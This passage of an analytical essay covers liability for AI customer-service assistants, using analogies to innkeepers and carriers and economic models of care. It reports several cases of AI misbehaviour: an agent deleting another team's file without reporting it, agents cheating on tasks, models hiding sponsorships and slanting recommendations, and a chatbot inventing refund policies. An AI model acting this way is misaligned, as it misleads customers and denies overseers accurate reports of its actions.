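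*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also gives evidence that some vulnerable people depend heavily on AI in real life. It describes conversations in which completely isolated users, some of whom had suffered financial collapse or lived in abusive homes, called an AI their "only hope" or only outlet. Some of these conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges, much like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. The examples show how serious dependence can become, but not how often a bank's or landlord's assistant will encounter it.

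### Whether customers can protect themselves

A customer who suspects bias can sometimes remove it with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) on the customer's side removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. This kind of self-help did not apply to harmful products, so it offers least to people like the borrower in financial trouble.

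Customers will use such a prompt only if they suspect they need it. When models in Wu and colleagues' second experiment brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never recommended the payday lenders, did not disclose the flight's sponsorship in at least 95% of these cases. A deployer could avoid much of this problem by having its website label sponsored options automatically, instead of relying on the model to disclose the sponsorship.

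Checking facts may not help much either. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stops. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that models promoted sponsored books mostly through emphasis. Models told to persuade openly used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and they added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often. Fabrication was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books. Without a goal of persuading, the models described both groups in almost the same way, so the difference came from the deployer's instructions.

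Assistants seem to persuade people about as well as other people do. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour. A later analysis of eight studies also found no significant difference. This weakens the argument that customers need special protection because AI is unusually persuasive. Unlike a salesperson, though, an assistant can hold thousands of conversations at once.

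People may also trust an assistant's mistakes without any persuasion. Wu and colleagues cite research by Spatharioti and others in which people relied too heavily on AI when searching for information. This gives some support to the Hamm court's view that consumers particularly trust answers from a computer, but it does not prove that they trust AI more than a clerk. People do not always check an answer even when checking is easy. Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot even though its answer linked to the correct policy.

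Warnings can fail because of where they appear or how the assistant words them. In the anorexia example, the model advised checking with a health professional only after giving detailed instructions for losing weight. The models promoting books sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which turned a disclosure into another reason to buy. A fixed notice written by the deployer avoids the wording problem. These examples do not show how many people change their behaviour after reading a warning.

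### How much models differ

How often an AI agent cheats can depend greatly on the model it uses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

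This test measures whether agents cheat on tasks, not how they treat customers. An agent that never tampers with a scoring system might still push an expensive flight. The tracker scores sycophancy and dark patterns (manipulative tactics) separately, and those scores are more relevant to customer service. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. A deployer that looked only at the cheating score would miss what may be a bigger problem for its customers.

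Small differences between models may be due to chance. Faisal notes that each variant ran only five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Published comparisons like these make it easy for a hotel to avoid the worst models, and give developers a commercial reason to improve their scores.

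### From test results to real harm

None of these percentages measures how often real customers are harmed. KnownLieBench puts the firm's interests in conflict with the customer's, whereas many real customers only ask routine questions, such as when breakfast starts. The flight experiments gave models written instructions but did not include the filters or human checks that a deployer might add. Tests can also miss problems that appear only with real people. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says an agent did worse in a real shop mainly because human customers "created all of these strange scenarios". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set up the shop to see how the simulation results would carry over to real business.

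User reports provide examples of misbehavior but don't establish how often it happens. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified, and the published ones come from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each report, and customers who never noticed a wrong answer could not have reported it.

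To estimate the harm an assistant causes, a deployer would need to know how often it misleads customers, how many of them act on what it says, and how much they lose. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a year and gives a misleading answer in 1% of them. There are 1,000 victims if one in ten of those 10,000 customers loses money as a result, but only ten if one in a thousand does. Laboratory tests can help estimate how often an assistant misleads customers, but they are of little use for estimating how many customers act on its answers or how much they lose.

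Deployers are better placed to find out, because they have the conversation logs and can compare them with later complaints and refunds. The counts that New York City's draft rule would require are not enough, because a firm may count a problem as solved when the customer has believed a wrong answer. To find those cases, a firm would have to check a sample of answers against its policies and follow up with the customers who received wrong ones.

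## Whether the comparison with inns and carriers holds

Clerks also give customers wrong answers, and most firms owe only ordinary care when that happens. Mistakes by assistants alone therefore do not justify a special duty. The case for one depends on whether customers are in much the same position with a firm's assistant as travellers were with innkeepers and carriers. Tenants, debtors and stranded airline passengers often are, but most shoppers are not.

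### Control of the service

An innkeeper was liable for the pasture and roommates he chose for his guests. A deployer makes similar choices when it picks a model and decides which records the model can read and what it may do without a person's approval. An airline whose assistant rebooks passengers also controls the fare rules and the tickets. A landlord keeps the rent ledger and decides when to seek an eviction, and a lender runs the account that its collection assistant discusses. Retailers control their stock and prices. Deployers have less control in health care, where a good answer depends partly on symptoms that only the patient can describe.

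The developer controls much of the rest. *Governing AI Agents*, by the law professor Noam Kolt, suggests allocating liability by each company's ability to prevent a harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would look at who had the results of safety tests, who could change the system, and who had the money and expertise to act. Under that test, the hotel would be liable for a room record that left out the steps, and the developer for a model that outputs a yes when it has no information. The innkeeper's rule would let the guest claim full damages from the hotel, which could then try to recover a share from the developer.

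A family guesthouse can test its assistant on guests' most common questions, even if it cannot inspect the model it rents from a technology company. Similarly, the railway in *Readhead* had to test its wheels as well as anyone could, but did not have to pay for a flaw that no test would have found. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a press report about a founder who ran sales and customer service with AI tools. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent more errors. The report described a $1.8 billion company, so he could afford to do this.

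The objection is much stronger against strict liability, which would make the guesthouse pay for faults it could not have found. Ramakrishnan considers a small business whose customer-service model malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on. He doubts that either contract law or agency law binds the business, and suggests that a careless developer might owe the customer compensation. He is probably too pessimistic about contract law, since a court held State Farm to its computer's mistake. A claim against the developer would still help if the business could not pay.

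Customers also control part of the conversation, and some use it to manipulate the assistant. The old law denied claims to customers who caused their own losses, such as a guest who invited the thief into the room. The customer who reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80% discount would lose on the same principle. But a firm should expect a worried patient to ask leading questions, and doing so is not manipulation. The law could reasonably require the firm to prove manipulation, since the firm usually has the full conversation.

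### Checking answers and proving fault

Shoppers can usually check a price at the checkout and return goods that do not match the description. An airline passenger could look up the fare rules, but Moffatt had little reason to do so after getting a clear answer. A tenant cannot see whether the landlord's office has told its lawyers about a payment agreement. Debtors may have no reliable record of the interest and fees a lender has added. Patients are in the weakest position because they often lack the knowledge to judge a medical answer and may discover a mistake only when they get worse.

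Chat logs remove much of the difficulty of proof that worried Holt and Mansfield, because a transcript shows exactly what an assistant wrote. Moffatt needed only a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had said. This seriously weakens the argument for strict liability, which rested largely on the courts' inability to uncover the facts.

A transcript does not show whether the firm was careless, though. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities in more detail than human agents do, but that outsiders know little about how companies design and test them. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Ramakrishnan adds that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access. A customer may therefore be able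 to prove that an answer was wrong but not which precaution the firm neglected. That is a good reason to make the firm explain what precautions it took.

In health cases it may also be unclear whether the assistant's answer caused the harm. Herbosch compares this problem to medical malpractice, where doctors may not know whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. He argues that courts can extend the solutions they already use in malpractice cases to these ones. The innkeeper's rule offers less help, since a guest whose money had disappeared from his room did not have to show that it would otherwise have been safe.

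### Lack of choice

Shoppers can usually go elsewhere, but few tenants can move house because they distrust a leasing assistant. Debtors do not choose who collects their debts, and someone who is ill may have only one hospital nearby. A passenger whose flight is cancelled can buy a seat on another airline, but the first airline still has the fare.

These customers would have been just as stuck if a human employee had answered them. AI makes their position worse mainly when the firm leaves them no other way to reach it. A landlord that also runs a staffed telephone line has a better argument against a special duty than one that sends every question to its assistant. Customers' lack of choice could also be a reason to limit disclaimers. English innkeepers had to accept travellers when they had room, so they could not demand a waiver in return for a bed. A court that followed this example might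 not let a landlord make tenants accept the risk of wrong answers about their own leases.

Like the medieval stranger, customers also do not know whom to trust. A bank's customer may not know which model the bank uses and cannot see how the bank has set it up.

### Entrusting a person or property

The comparison is weakest on custody, because most people who use an assistant hand over only a question. Courts have been reluctant to find custody even when a guest was staying in a motel or a child had used an app for months.

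Custody matters most when a customer wants protection from a danger the firm did not create. A hotel would already owe that protection to a guest who messages its assistant at night to say that a stranger is trying to open her door, but an online shop ordinarily would not owe it to a shopper who sent the same message. If the firm's own assistant misled a customer, the customer does not need to show custody.

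Some assistants have power over something valuable. If an airline's assistant cancels the wrong ticket, the passenger loses something she entrusted to the airline, much like someone whose parcel is lost by a carrier. A bank's customer is in a similar position if the bank's assistant sends a payment to the wrong account. The carrier's rule therefore suits assistants that act on a customer's account better than those that only answer questions. It is also easier to apply to them, because the firm's records should show who owned the ticket and what the assistant did with it.

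Most of these losses are purely economic, which is a serious objection to borrowing from the law of inns. Innkeepers were strictly liable for a guest's money, but the law treats stolen coins as lost property. It is more cautious about imposing liability for losses caused by bad information, because one mistake can affect an unlimited number of people.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this caution with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report and lost money, but could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. He also imagines that a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader for failing to keep it in its cage. Under the existing rules, an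 AI developer whose model defrauds a stranger is in the same legal position as the trader.

A deployer has a weaker defence. The *Ultramares* rule has exceptions for contracts and for people whom the defendant invited to rely on a statement, and the hotel invited the guest to ask about the room, knowing she might book it because of the answer. Ramakrishnan also observes that courts have been more willing to protect people from economic loss when one side is especially dependent and vulnerable, which helps tenants and debtors more than shoppers. These arguments establish only a duty of ordinary care, which Air Canada already owed Moffatt, and not strict liability.

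### Spreading the losses

A large airline can cover the cost of wrong answers by adding a few cents to each fare. Smaller firms can buy insurance. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, names Munich Re and Vouch as companies that offer cover for AI risks. She expects insurers to set more accurate premiums as they collect data, and to encourage their customers to be more careful.

Losses caused by assistants can be harder to spread than losses from theft at an inn. A thief usually robbed one guest or a few, while an assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. An airline could survive mistakenly promising refunds to 10,000 passengers, but a small travel agency might not. Legislatures could cap liability for blameless errors, as they did for innkeepers. Spreading losses can also raise prices for vulnerable customers, because a landlord that pays more for insurance may raise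 the rent.

### Negligence with help on proof

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for developers. The same general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and deal with customers, so a rule designed for one kind of business will miss many of the ways it can cause harm. Negligence also lets a court consider benefits to people who do not pay for them. Under strict liability, a hospital that offered a free advice service would have to pay for every error but would earn nothing from the good answers, so it might close the service even if it helped most patients.

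He defends negligence liability but accepts that claimants need more help with proof. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for cases in which a model behaves in a clearly flawed way. The claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could, but need not, infer carelessness from the behaviour. In a stronger version, the developer, much like the coach owner in *Stokes v. Saltonstall*, would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts might define a clear flaw as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a breach of people's clear expectations of safety.

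Either version would help a customer who was refused a refund because an assistant invented a policy. It is harder to infer carelessness from an ordinary mistake about baggage fees, because even a well-tested assistant will sometimes be wrong. The only justification for shifting the burden in those cases would be that the firm has better access to the evidence.

Ramakrishnan considers the objection that if claims were easier to prove, the public might learn less about dangerous products, because lawyers who must prove fault dig up internal documents. He cites studies suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than damages do. He replies that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. He also expects claimants to keep investigating in the hope of larger awards, and points to the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI rushed out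 a model over the objections of safety staff. That incentive exists in a lawsuit over a death, but nobody would pay for such an investigation to recover a C$650 fare difference.

### The assistant as an employee

Lior prefers employer liability, at least for now. She thinks negligence is hard to apply because nobody yet agrees on what precautions firms should take or how likely and serious the harms are. In her account, the law often applies strict liability to a new technology at first and moves towards negligence as people learn to use it safely. Employer liability also ensures that someone can pay, since an AI system has no money of its own.

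An employer is not normally liable when an employee abandons the job to do something of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. Lior argues that AI agents have no frolics because they exist only to carry out the tasks people give them, even when they do so badly. In her view, their principal is whoever can best influence them through monitoring, supervision and guidance. She expects this to be the developer at first, and more often the operator as use spreads. If there are several principals, each would be liable for the whole loss. This would help the hotel guest, who could sue either company without working out which was more to blame.

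Ramakrishnan's examples show several weaknesses in this approach. In one, an AI agent assigned to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch the usual rule considerably. This objection matters less for a hotel's assistant, which talks only to people who contact the hotel.

His example of a poisonous mushroom is more damaging. A court might call a model negligent if it makes up the answer that the mushroom is safe to eat. But if the model accurately repeats that error from a database its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability. Likewise, an assistant that accurately read a faulty record of the step-free room did what a careful clerk would have done, so the guest would need a claim against the hotel for its own carelessness in keeping the record.

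Courts could instead compare a model's error rate with that of human professionals. Ramakrishnan points out that this comparison stops working once most of those professionals use the same model, because their error rate would then reflect the model's own errors. He also worries that developers liable for their models' negligence might spend money on training the models to refuse suspicious requests when checking users' identities would prevent at least as much misuse.

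### Guidance from agency law

Kolt borrows ideas from agency law, such as liability for negligent selection and supervision, but does not apply that law directly to AI. He doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits systems that behave so unpredictably. Lior would have courts ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. That reading would also give AB 316 the most effect.

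Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on the problem alleged in the Uber litigation, that liability based on control gives companies a reason to exercise less control. Kolt's test partly avoids this problem because it considers what a company could have done. Lior's test is more vulnerable to it because actual supervision is one of the factors she would use to identify the principal.

Kolt warns that a higher standard of care could drive well-funded developers away from specialised assistants. Companies with fewer resources could then take over the market with less reliable products. This is a strong argument against applying heightened care to AI assistants. The innkeeper's model partly avoids the problem because the duty comes from the deployer's business. A hospital would owe patients the same care whether it used a specialised model or a general one, so it would have no legal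 reason to choose the worse product. Developers might still leave the market if hospitals insisted on passing the cost of claims back to them.

Desai and Riedl go further and call it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. They fear that this language could lead to legal personhood for software, giving it rights and shielding the companies behind it from liability. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a firm can limit an assistant's authority through application programming interfaces, which programs use to send each other requests. Like a discount limit in checkout software, this restricts what a leasing assistant can do but not what it tells a tenant.

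They also find that alignment work lacks an equivalent of the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. Adding one would not necessarily help customers, because the hotel's assistant works for the hotel and, if loyal, might recommend its most expensive room. Kolt leaves open whether a company may expect its agents to serve its commercial interests.

### Products and professionals

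Herbosch argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and require only targeted changes to tort law. The main difficulties come from systems that are unusually complex and opaque, or that bring large benefits to people other than their buyers. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes strict liability, and this would give developers a direct reason to spend more on data. Ramakrishnan explains why courts might resist, since a manufacturing defect usually means a flaw in one item, such as a badly assembled car, while poor training data affects every copy of a model.

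Ramakrishnan cites proposals by Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi to hold developers to a professional standard modelled on the negligence rules for doctors. This standard suits health and legal advice, where customers already expect professional care, better than it suits questions about parcels. A fiduciary duty, which innkeepers never owed their guests, would go further by requiring the firm to put the customer's interests first. That could stop an assistant from pushing sponsored flights on people who cannot afford them, but it makes little sense for a debt collector, whose job is to get money from the customer.

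### Borrowing one part of the old law

A court or legislature that adopted the whole regime would have to impose strict liability for lost property, a higher standard of care for people's safety and a duty to serve every customer. Much of this could not sensibly apply to a shop's AI assistant. Two parts of the old law could work on their own.

The reversed burden of proof from the coach cases could apply when a customer shows that an assistant gave a false answer about something in the firm's own records, such as a rent deadline or a refund rule, and that she lost money by relying on it. The firm would have to pay unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. This rule suits tenancy, debt and airline rebooking, where the firm has nearly all the evidence. In ordinary retail, a right to return the goods often makes the rule unnecessary. It would also give firms a reason to test their assistants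 and keep the results.

The other part is the rule in Goddard, which made a railway liable for a brakeman's abuse of a passenger whether or not he was doing his job. Applying that rule to assistants would settle the dispute between Lior and Ramakrishnan over frolics. It would also address much of Desai and Riedl's concern, because the court treated the duty as the railway's own. A firm could be liable on the same basis without anyone treating its software as a legal person.

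This rule fits deliberate misconduct better than honest error. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in saying that an AI agent pursuing a goal has an intention, whether or not it is conscious, but thinks calling one negligent is often incoherent. The rule could therefore cover an assistant that knows a customer is owed a refund and invents a reason to refuse it, or one that threatens a debtor with arrest to make him pay. The firm could not defend itself by showing that it had told the assistant to be honest. Some courts would resist applying the rule to assistants, since New York has abolished its version even for human staff. Where the rule survived, a firm might also owe punitive damages, for example if it left an assistant running after learning that it lied about refunds, much as the railway kept the brakeman on.

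## What economic models predict about spending on alignment

Many arguments about inns, carriers and AI assistants are predictions about money, for example that strict liability would make firms more careful. Economists examine these predictions with a model in which a firm chooses whatever costs it least. This simple model helps identify the facts each prediction depends on. For AI assistants, the share of victims who claim compensation may matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

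### How a firm chooses its level of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard version. A firm spends x on care. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If the harm would cost the victim L, the total cost to the firm and the victim is:

x + p(x)L

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this total. At x*, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected loss.

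Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the harm, so its costs are x + p(x)L and it chooses x*. The court needs to find out only what the victim lost.

Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the court requires pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the court requires x*, the firm gains nothing by spending more. If the firm spends less, it has to pay x + p(x)L, which is at least x* + p(x*)L and so more than x* alone. The firm therefore chooses x* again. The two rules produce the same care, but the firm bears the remaining loss under strict liability, while the victim bears it under negligence.

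To set the right standard, the court has to know how much each precaution costs and how much it reduces risk. If the standard is too low, the firm does only what is required. If it is slightly too high, the firm still complies, but if it is far too high, the firm saves money by ignoring it and paying for the harm. A firm that cannot predict how a court will judge its precautions may spend more than x* to reduce its risk of liability.

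In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell deliberately left out legal costs and the fairness of who bears the loss, both of which matter to a hotel guest with a small claim.

### A hotel assistant with a million chats

In a hypothetical example, a hotel chain's assistant has 1,000,000 chats a year, and each harmful error costs a customer $200. Without prevention, these errors occur in 0.5% of chats. Basic testing costs $200,000 and reduces the rate to 0.2%. Deeper alignment work costs $450,000, including the basic testing, and reduces it to 0.05%.

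| Effort | Cost of effort | Harm to customers | Total cost | Hotel pays: negligence, all victims claim | Hotel pays: strict liability, 30% claim | Hotel pays: negligence, 30% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Basic testing | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| Deeper work | $450,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 | $450,000 | $480,000 | $450,000 |

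Deeper work has the lowest total cost. It costs $250,000 more than basic testing and saves customers another $300,000. If every victim claims, strict liability makes the hotel pay the total cost, so the hotel chooses deeper work.

The negligence columns assume that the court requires only basic testing, perhaps because most hotels do no more. The hotel then spends only $200,000, and its customers bear $400,000 in losses. A court applying heightened care could require the deeper work instead. Basic testing alone would then cost the hotel $600,000 including damages, so it would do the deeper work for $450,000. But the judge would need evidence that the deeper work was possible and of how many errors it would prevent.

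### When few victims claim

Few people would sue over $200, and some never discover that the assistant misled them. If 30% of victims claim, a hotel under strict liability spends least by making no effort. It pays $300,000 in damages, whereas testing and damages together would cost $320,000 with basic testing and $480,000 with deeper work. Under negligence, the hotel still does basic testing, because spending $200,000 on it removes the entire $300,000 liability. Under strict liability, the same testing would reduce damages by only $180,000.

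On these figures, strict liability produces deeper work only if more than about 83% of victims claim, and no effort if fewer than a third do. Negligence produces basic testing as long as more than 20% claim. This is a serious problem for applying the innkeeper's strict rule to small errors by assistants. By contrast, a medieval traveller whose money had disappeared knew about the loss and often had good reason to sue.

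Requiring heightened care alone could make matters worse. If the court required deeper work and only 30% of victims claimed, the hotel would stop even the basic testing, because it would rather pay $300,000 in damages than $450,000 to comply. It would do the deeper work only if more than 62.5% claimed. Reversing the burden of proof could help victims win. If only 15% would otherwise recover their losses, the hotel would skip basic testing even under negligence. The reversed burden might raise that share above 20%, enough to make basic testing worthwhile.

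*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. Deployers that bear only part of the cost of AI failures spend too little on checking the AI's work. They also have little reason to consider the benefit to other deployers, which can use the tools and safety knowledge that the checking produces.

Larger damages can make up for claims that are never brought. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. At a 30% claim rate, the hotel would pay $200/0.3, or about $667, for each error that led to a claim. Its expected damages would again equal the full harm, so under strict liability it would choose deeper work.

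But the court would have to estimate the claim rate, and larger awards would raise it. If 60% of victims claimed because the award was $667, the hotel would pay twice the harm it had caused. The state could instead collect the extra amount as a fine, which would not encourage more claims.

Shavell gives an example in which a harm of $100 is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which reduces the risk to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no precaution. If victims always sued, the total cost would fall from $100 to $4, including the occasional lawsuit. A minimum award, like the one in California's companion-chatbot law, makes small claims more worth bringing.

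Lawsuits also use up money that could have prevented or compensated harm. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Even after the deeper work, 500 of the hotel's customers a year would have claims worth $100,000 in total. Spending another $100,000 to handle them would raise the total cost under strict liability to $650,000, compared with $600,000 under negligence if customers did not sue a hotel that had done its basic testing. In this example, strict liability therefore costs less only if claims can be paid cheaply, such as through automatic refunds.

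### How much work to give the assistant

A firm also decides how often to use its assistant. Shavell calls this the level of activity. If z is the number of uses and b(z) the firm's benefit from them, the aim is to maximise:

b(z) − z(x + p(x)L)

Here x is the cost of care for each use of the assistant, x* is the efficient level of x, and p(x)L is the expected harm from each use. The firm should keep expanding use until the benefit of the last use equals x* + p(x*)L. Under strict liability, it does so because it pays for both care and harm. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays only x*, so it expands use too far.

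After basic testing, each of the hotel's chats has a 0.2% chance of costing the customer $200, an average of 40 cents per chat. Suppose the hotel saves 30 cents whenever the assistant answers a question that a clerk would have answered correctly. The hotel gives the question to the assistant under negligence but leaves it with the clerk under strict liability with full claims, because the 30-cent saving is then less than the 40 cents it expects to pay in damages.

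The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with dangerous AI behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented, because a court could not identify anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat releasing such a model as careless in itself. He accepts that judges rarely examine some ordinary choices, such as a truck driver's decision to take a longer and prettier route. A hotel's decision to let its assistant answer routine questions looks more like the driver's choice, so Weil's argument has some force there. A court could more easily criticise a hotel for letting an unreliable assistant advise guests about food allergies.

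Strict liability can also discourage useful answers whose benefits the firm does not capture, as Ramakrishnan argues. Shavell and Weil would address this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reason to block a particular kind of answer, since the developer would still pay for any harm that answer caused. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would be very hard to administer.

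### What customers know and can do

Competition could make liability unnecessary if customers knew how often each hotel's assistant made mistakes. In Shavell's model, customers would count their expected losses as part of the price of a room, and hotels that did not take worthwhile precautions would lose business.

Customers rarely know how often a particular hotel's assistant makes errors. If they know only the average error rate across all hotels, no hotel can charge more for a better assistant, so none spends money on improving its assistant unless the law makes it liable for errors. If customers also underestimate the average, a negligence rule can still lead hotels to take the right precautions, but customers will buy too much of the service. Strict liability corrects this by including the cost of errors in the price. Voluntary guarantees may not help, because customers who think errors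 are rare will not pay extra for a promise to cover them.

Customers can also prevent some losses themselves, but they have no financial reason to do so if the firm always compensates them in full. Shavell's solution is strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a customer who failed to take reasonable care recovers nothing. If the court sets the customer's standard of care correctly, both sides take the right precautions.

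Reasonable care would not require checking every answer. A phone call to the hotel that takes $5 worth of a guest's time is not worth making to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $1. A wheelchair user who could lose $2,000 on a ruined trip faces an expected loss of $10, so a call might be worthwhile, but she probably does not know the error rate. Once she has explained why she is asking, the hotel can arrange a check more easily than she can.

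### Passing the cost to the developer

Suppose basic testing is the hotel's job and only the developer can do the deeper work, which would cost it an extra $250,000. If the hotel has to pay for all the harm, that work would save it $300,000 in damages, so both companies gain if the hotel pays the developer any price between those two sums. The hotel could also ask for an indemnity, a promise by the developer to reimburse it for damages. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a contract between the two companies can change which of them bears the risk of liability.

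Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer invests in safety first. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies do their own safety training and compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the developer's fee, is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

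Here k is the agency's safety training data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task, and β measures how quickly more data reduces errors. The cost of errors that better training could prevent depends on b, while a covers everything else, including errors that would remain after perfect training.

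Tsoy finds that a law dividing existing liability between the developer and the agencies does not change their safety spending, because the developer charges a higher fee to cover its share. New liability encourages safety work by making preventable errors more expensive, but it also discourages investment by making the business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the errors for which the developer is newly liable.

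The developer may invest too little in alignment because it negotiates fees only after doing the work. Suppose $250,000 of work saves one hotel $300,000, and the developer and hotel then split the saving equally. The developer receives only $150,000, so it will not do the work. If the work also saves a second hotel $300,000, the developer receives $300,000 in total and goes ahead. Tsoy finds that a developer's return grows with the number of deployers it serves, but that the developer may still do less work than the deployers would collectively be willing to fund.

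A small deployer, such as a guesthouse whose assistant handles 10,000 chats a year with a 0.5% error rate, causes only $10,000 of harm a year, so it cannot justify spending $200,000 on testing. A developer that serves hundreds of guesthouses can spread that cost. Liability would therefore mainly affect which supplier the guesthouse chooses.

Contracts often fail to pass the incentive on. Suppose the developer agrees to reimburse the hotel for damages up to $50,000 a year. The developer would pay $50,000 whether customers lost $400,000 or $100,000, so the indemnity would give it no reason to do the deeper work. An indemnity is also worth little if the developer has no money.

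The hotel may not be able to tell whether the developer has done the work. In 1,000 test chats, it would find an average of two errors at the 0.2% rate and 0.5 at the 0.05% rate, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 10,000 chats, it could expect about 20 errors or 5. That difference is much easier to interpret, but the larger test costs more. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that voluntary guidelines could help deployers press for information about risks.

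*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several companies can each reduce a harm, any company that bears none of the liability will spend too little. Tsoy finds that dividing liability has no effect, and the disagreement is about how well contracts work. When Tsoy adds liability for the developer, the companies negotiate the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee, so they need to be able to observe that spending. If they cannot, it makes more sense to let customers claim directly from both companies. Colorado took a step in this direction with a 2026 law that, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains, divides fault for some discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

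*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a rule aimed only at deployers can reduce safety. In the simplest version of the model, a safer product earns more revenue, which the developer and deployer share, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they share revenue equally and, without regulation, each adds one unit of safety, for a total of 2. If a regulator then requires the deployer's finished product to reach 1.6, the developer can add nothing, because the deployer has to reach 1.6 anyway. The developer loses some revenue but saves more in costs, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

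Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both the developer and the deployer can improve safety and leave both companies better off. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that they do, and attributes the difference to their model's cost functions and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The danger of backfiring seems greater under negligence than under strict liability. A deployer that has met a negligence standard gains nothing from a safer model, so has no reason to pay the developer for one. Under strict liability, it would still save money on every error the developer prevented.

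### When a firm cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls a firm "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover the harm it might cause, and explains that such a firm has too little reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often works better than strict liability in this situation, because extra precautions can help the firm avoid liability altogether.

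In one hypothetical example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts that chance to 1%. An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm.

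Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. With the basic programme, it has a 1% chance of losing that amount, so its expected cost is $60 million, including the programme. The expected cost would be $75 million with the advanced programme and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the basic programme. If the advanced programme were enough to avoid liability for negligence, the developer would choose that one, because the total cost would be only $50 million.

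Ramakrishnan says negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but his figures do not support this if the developer considers only its expected costs. Its expected cost of doing nothing is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so no threat of damages would make it spend $200 million on the programme. Courts could therefore require somewhat more care than strict liability would produce, but not as much as society needs.

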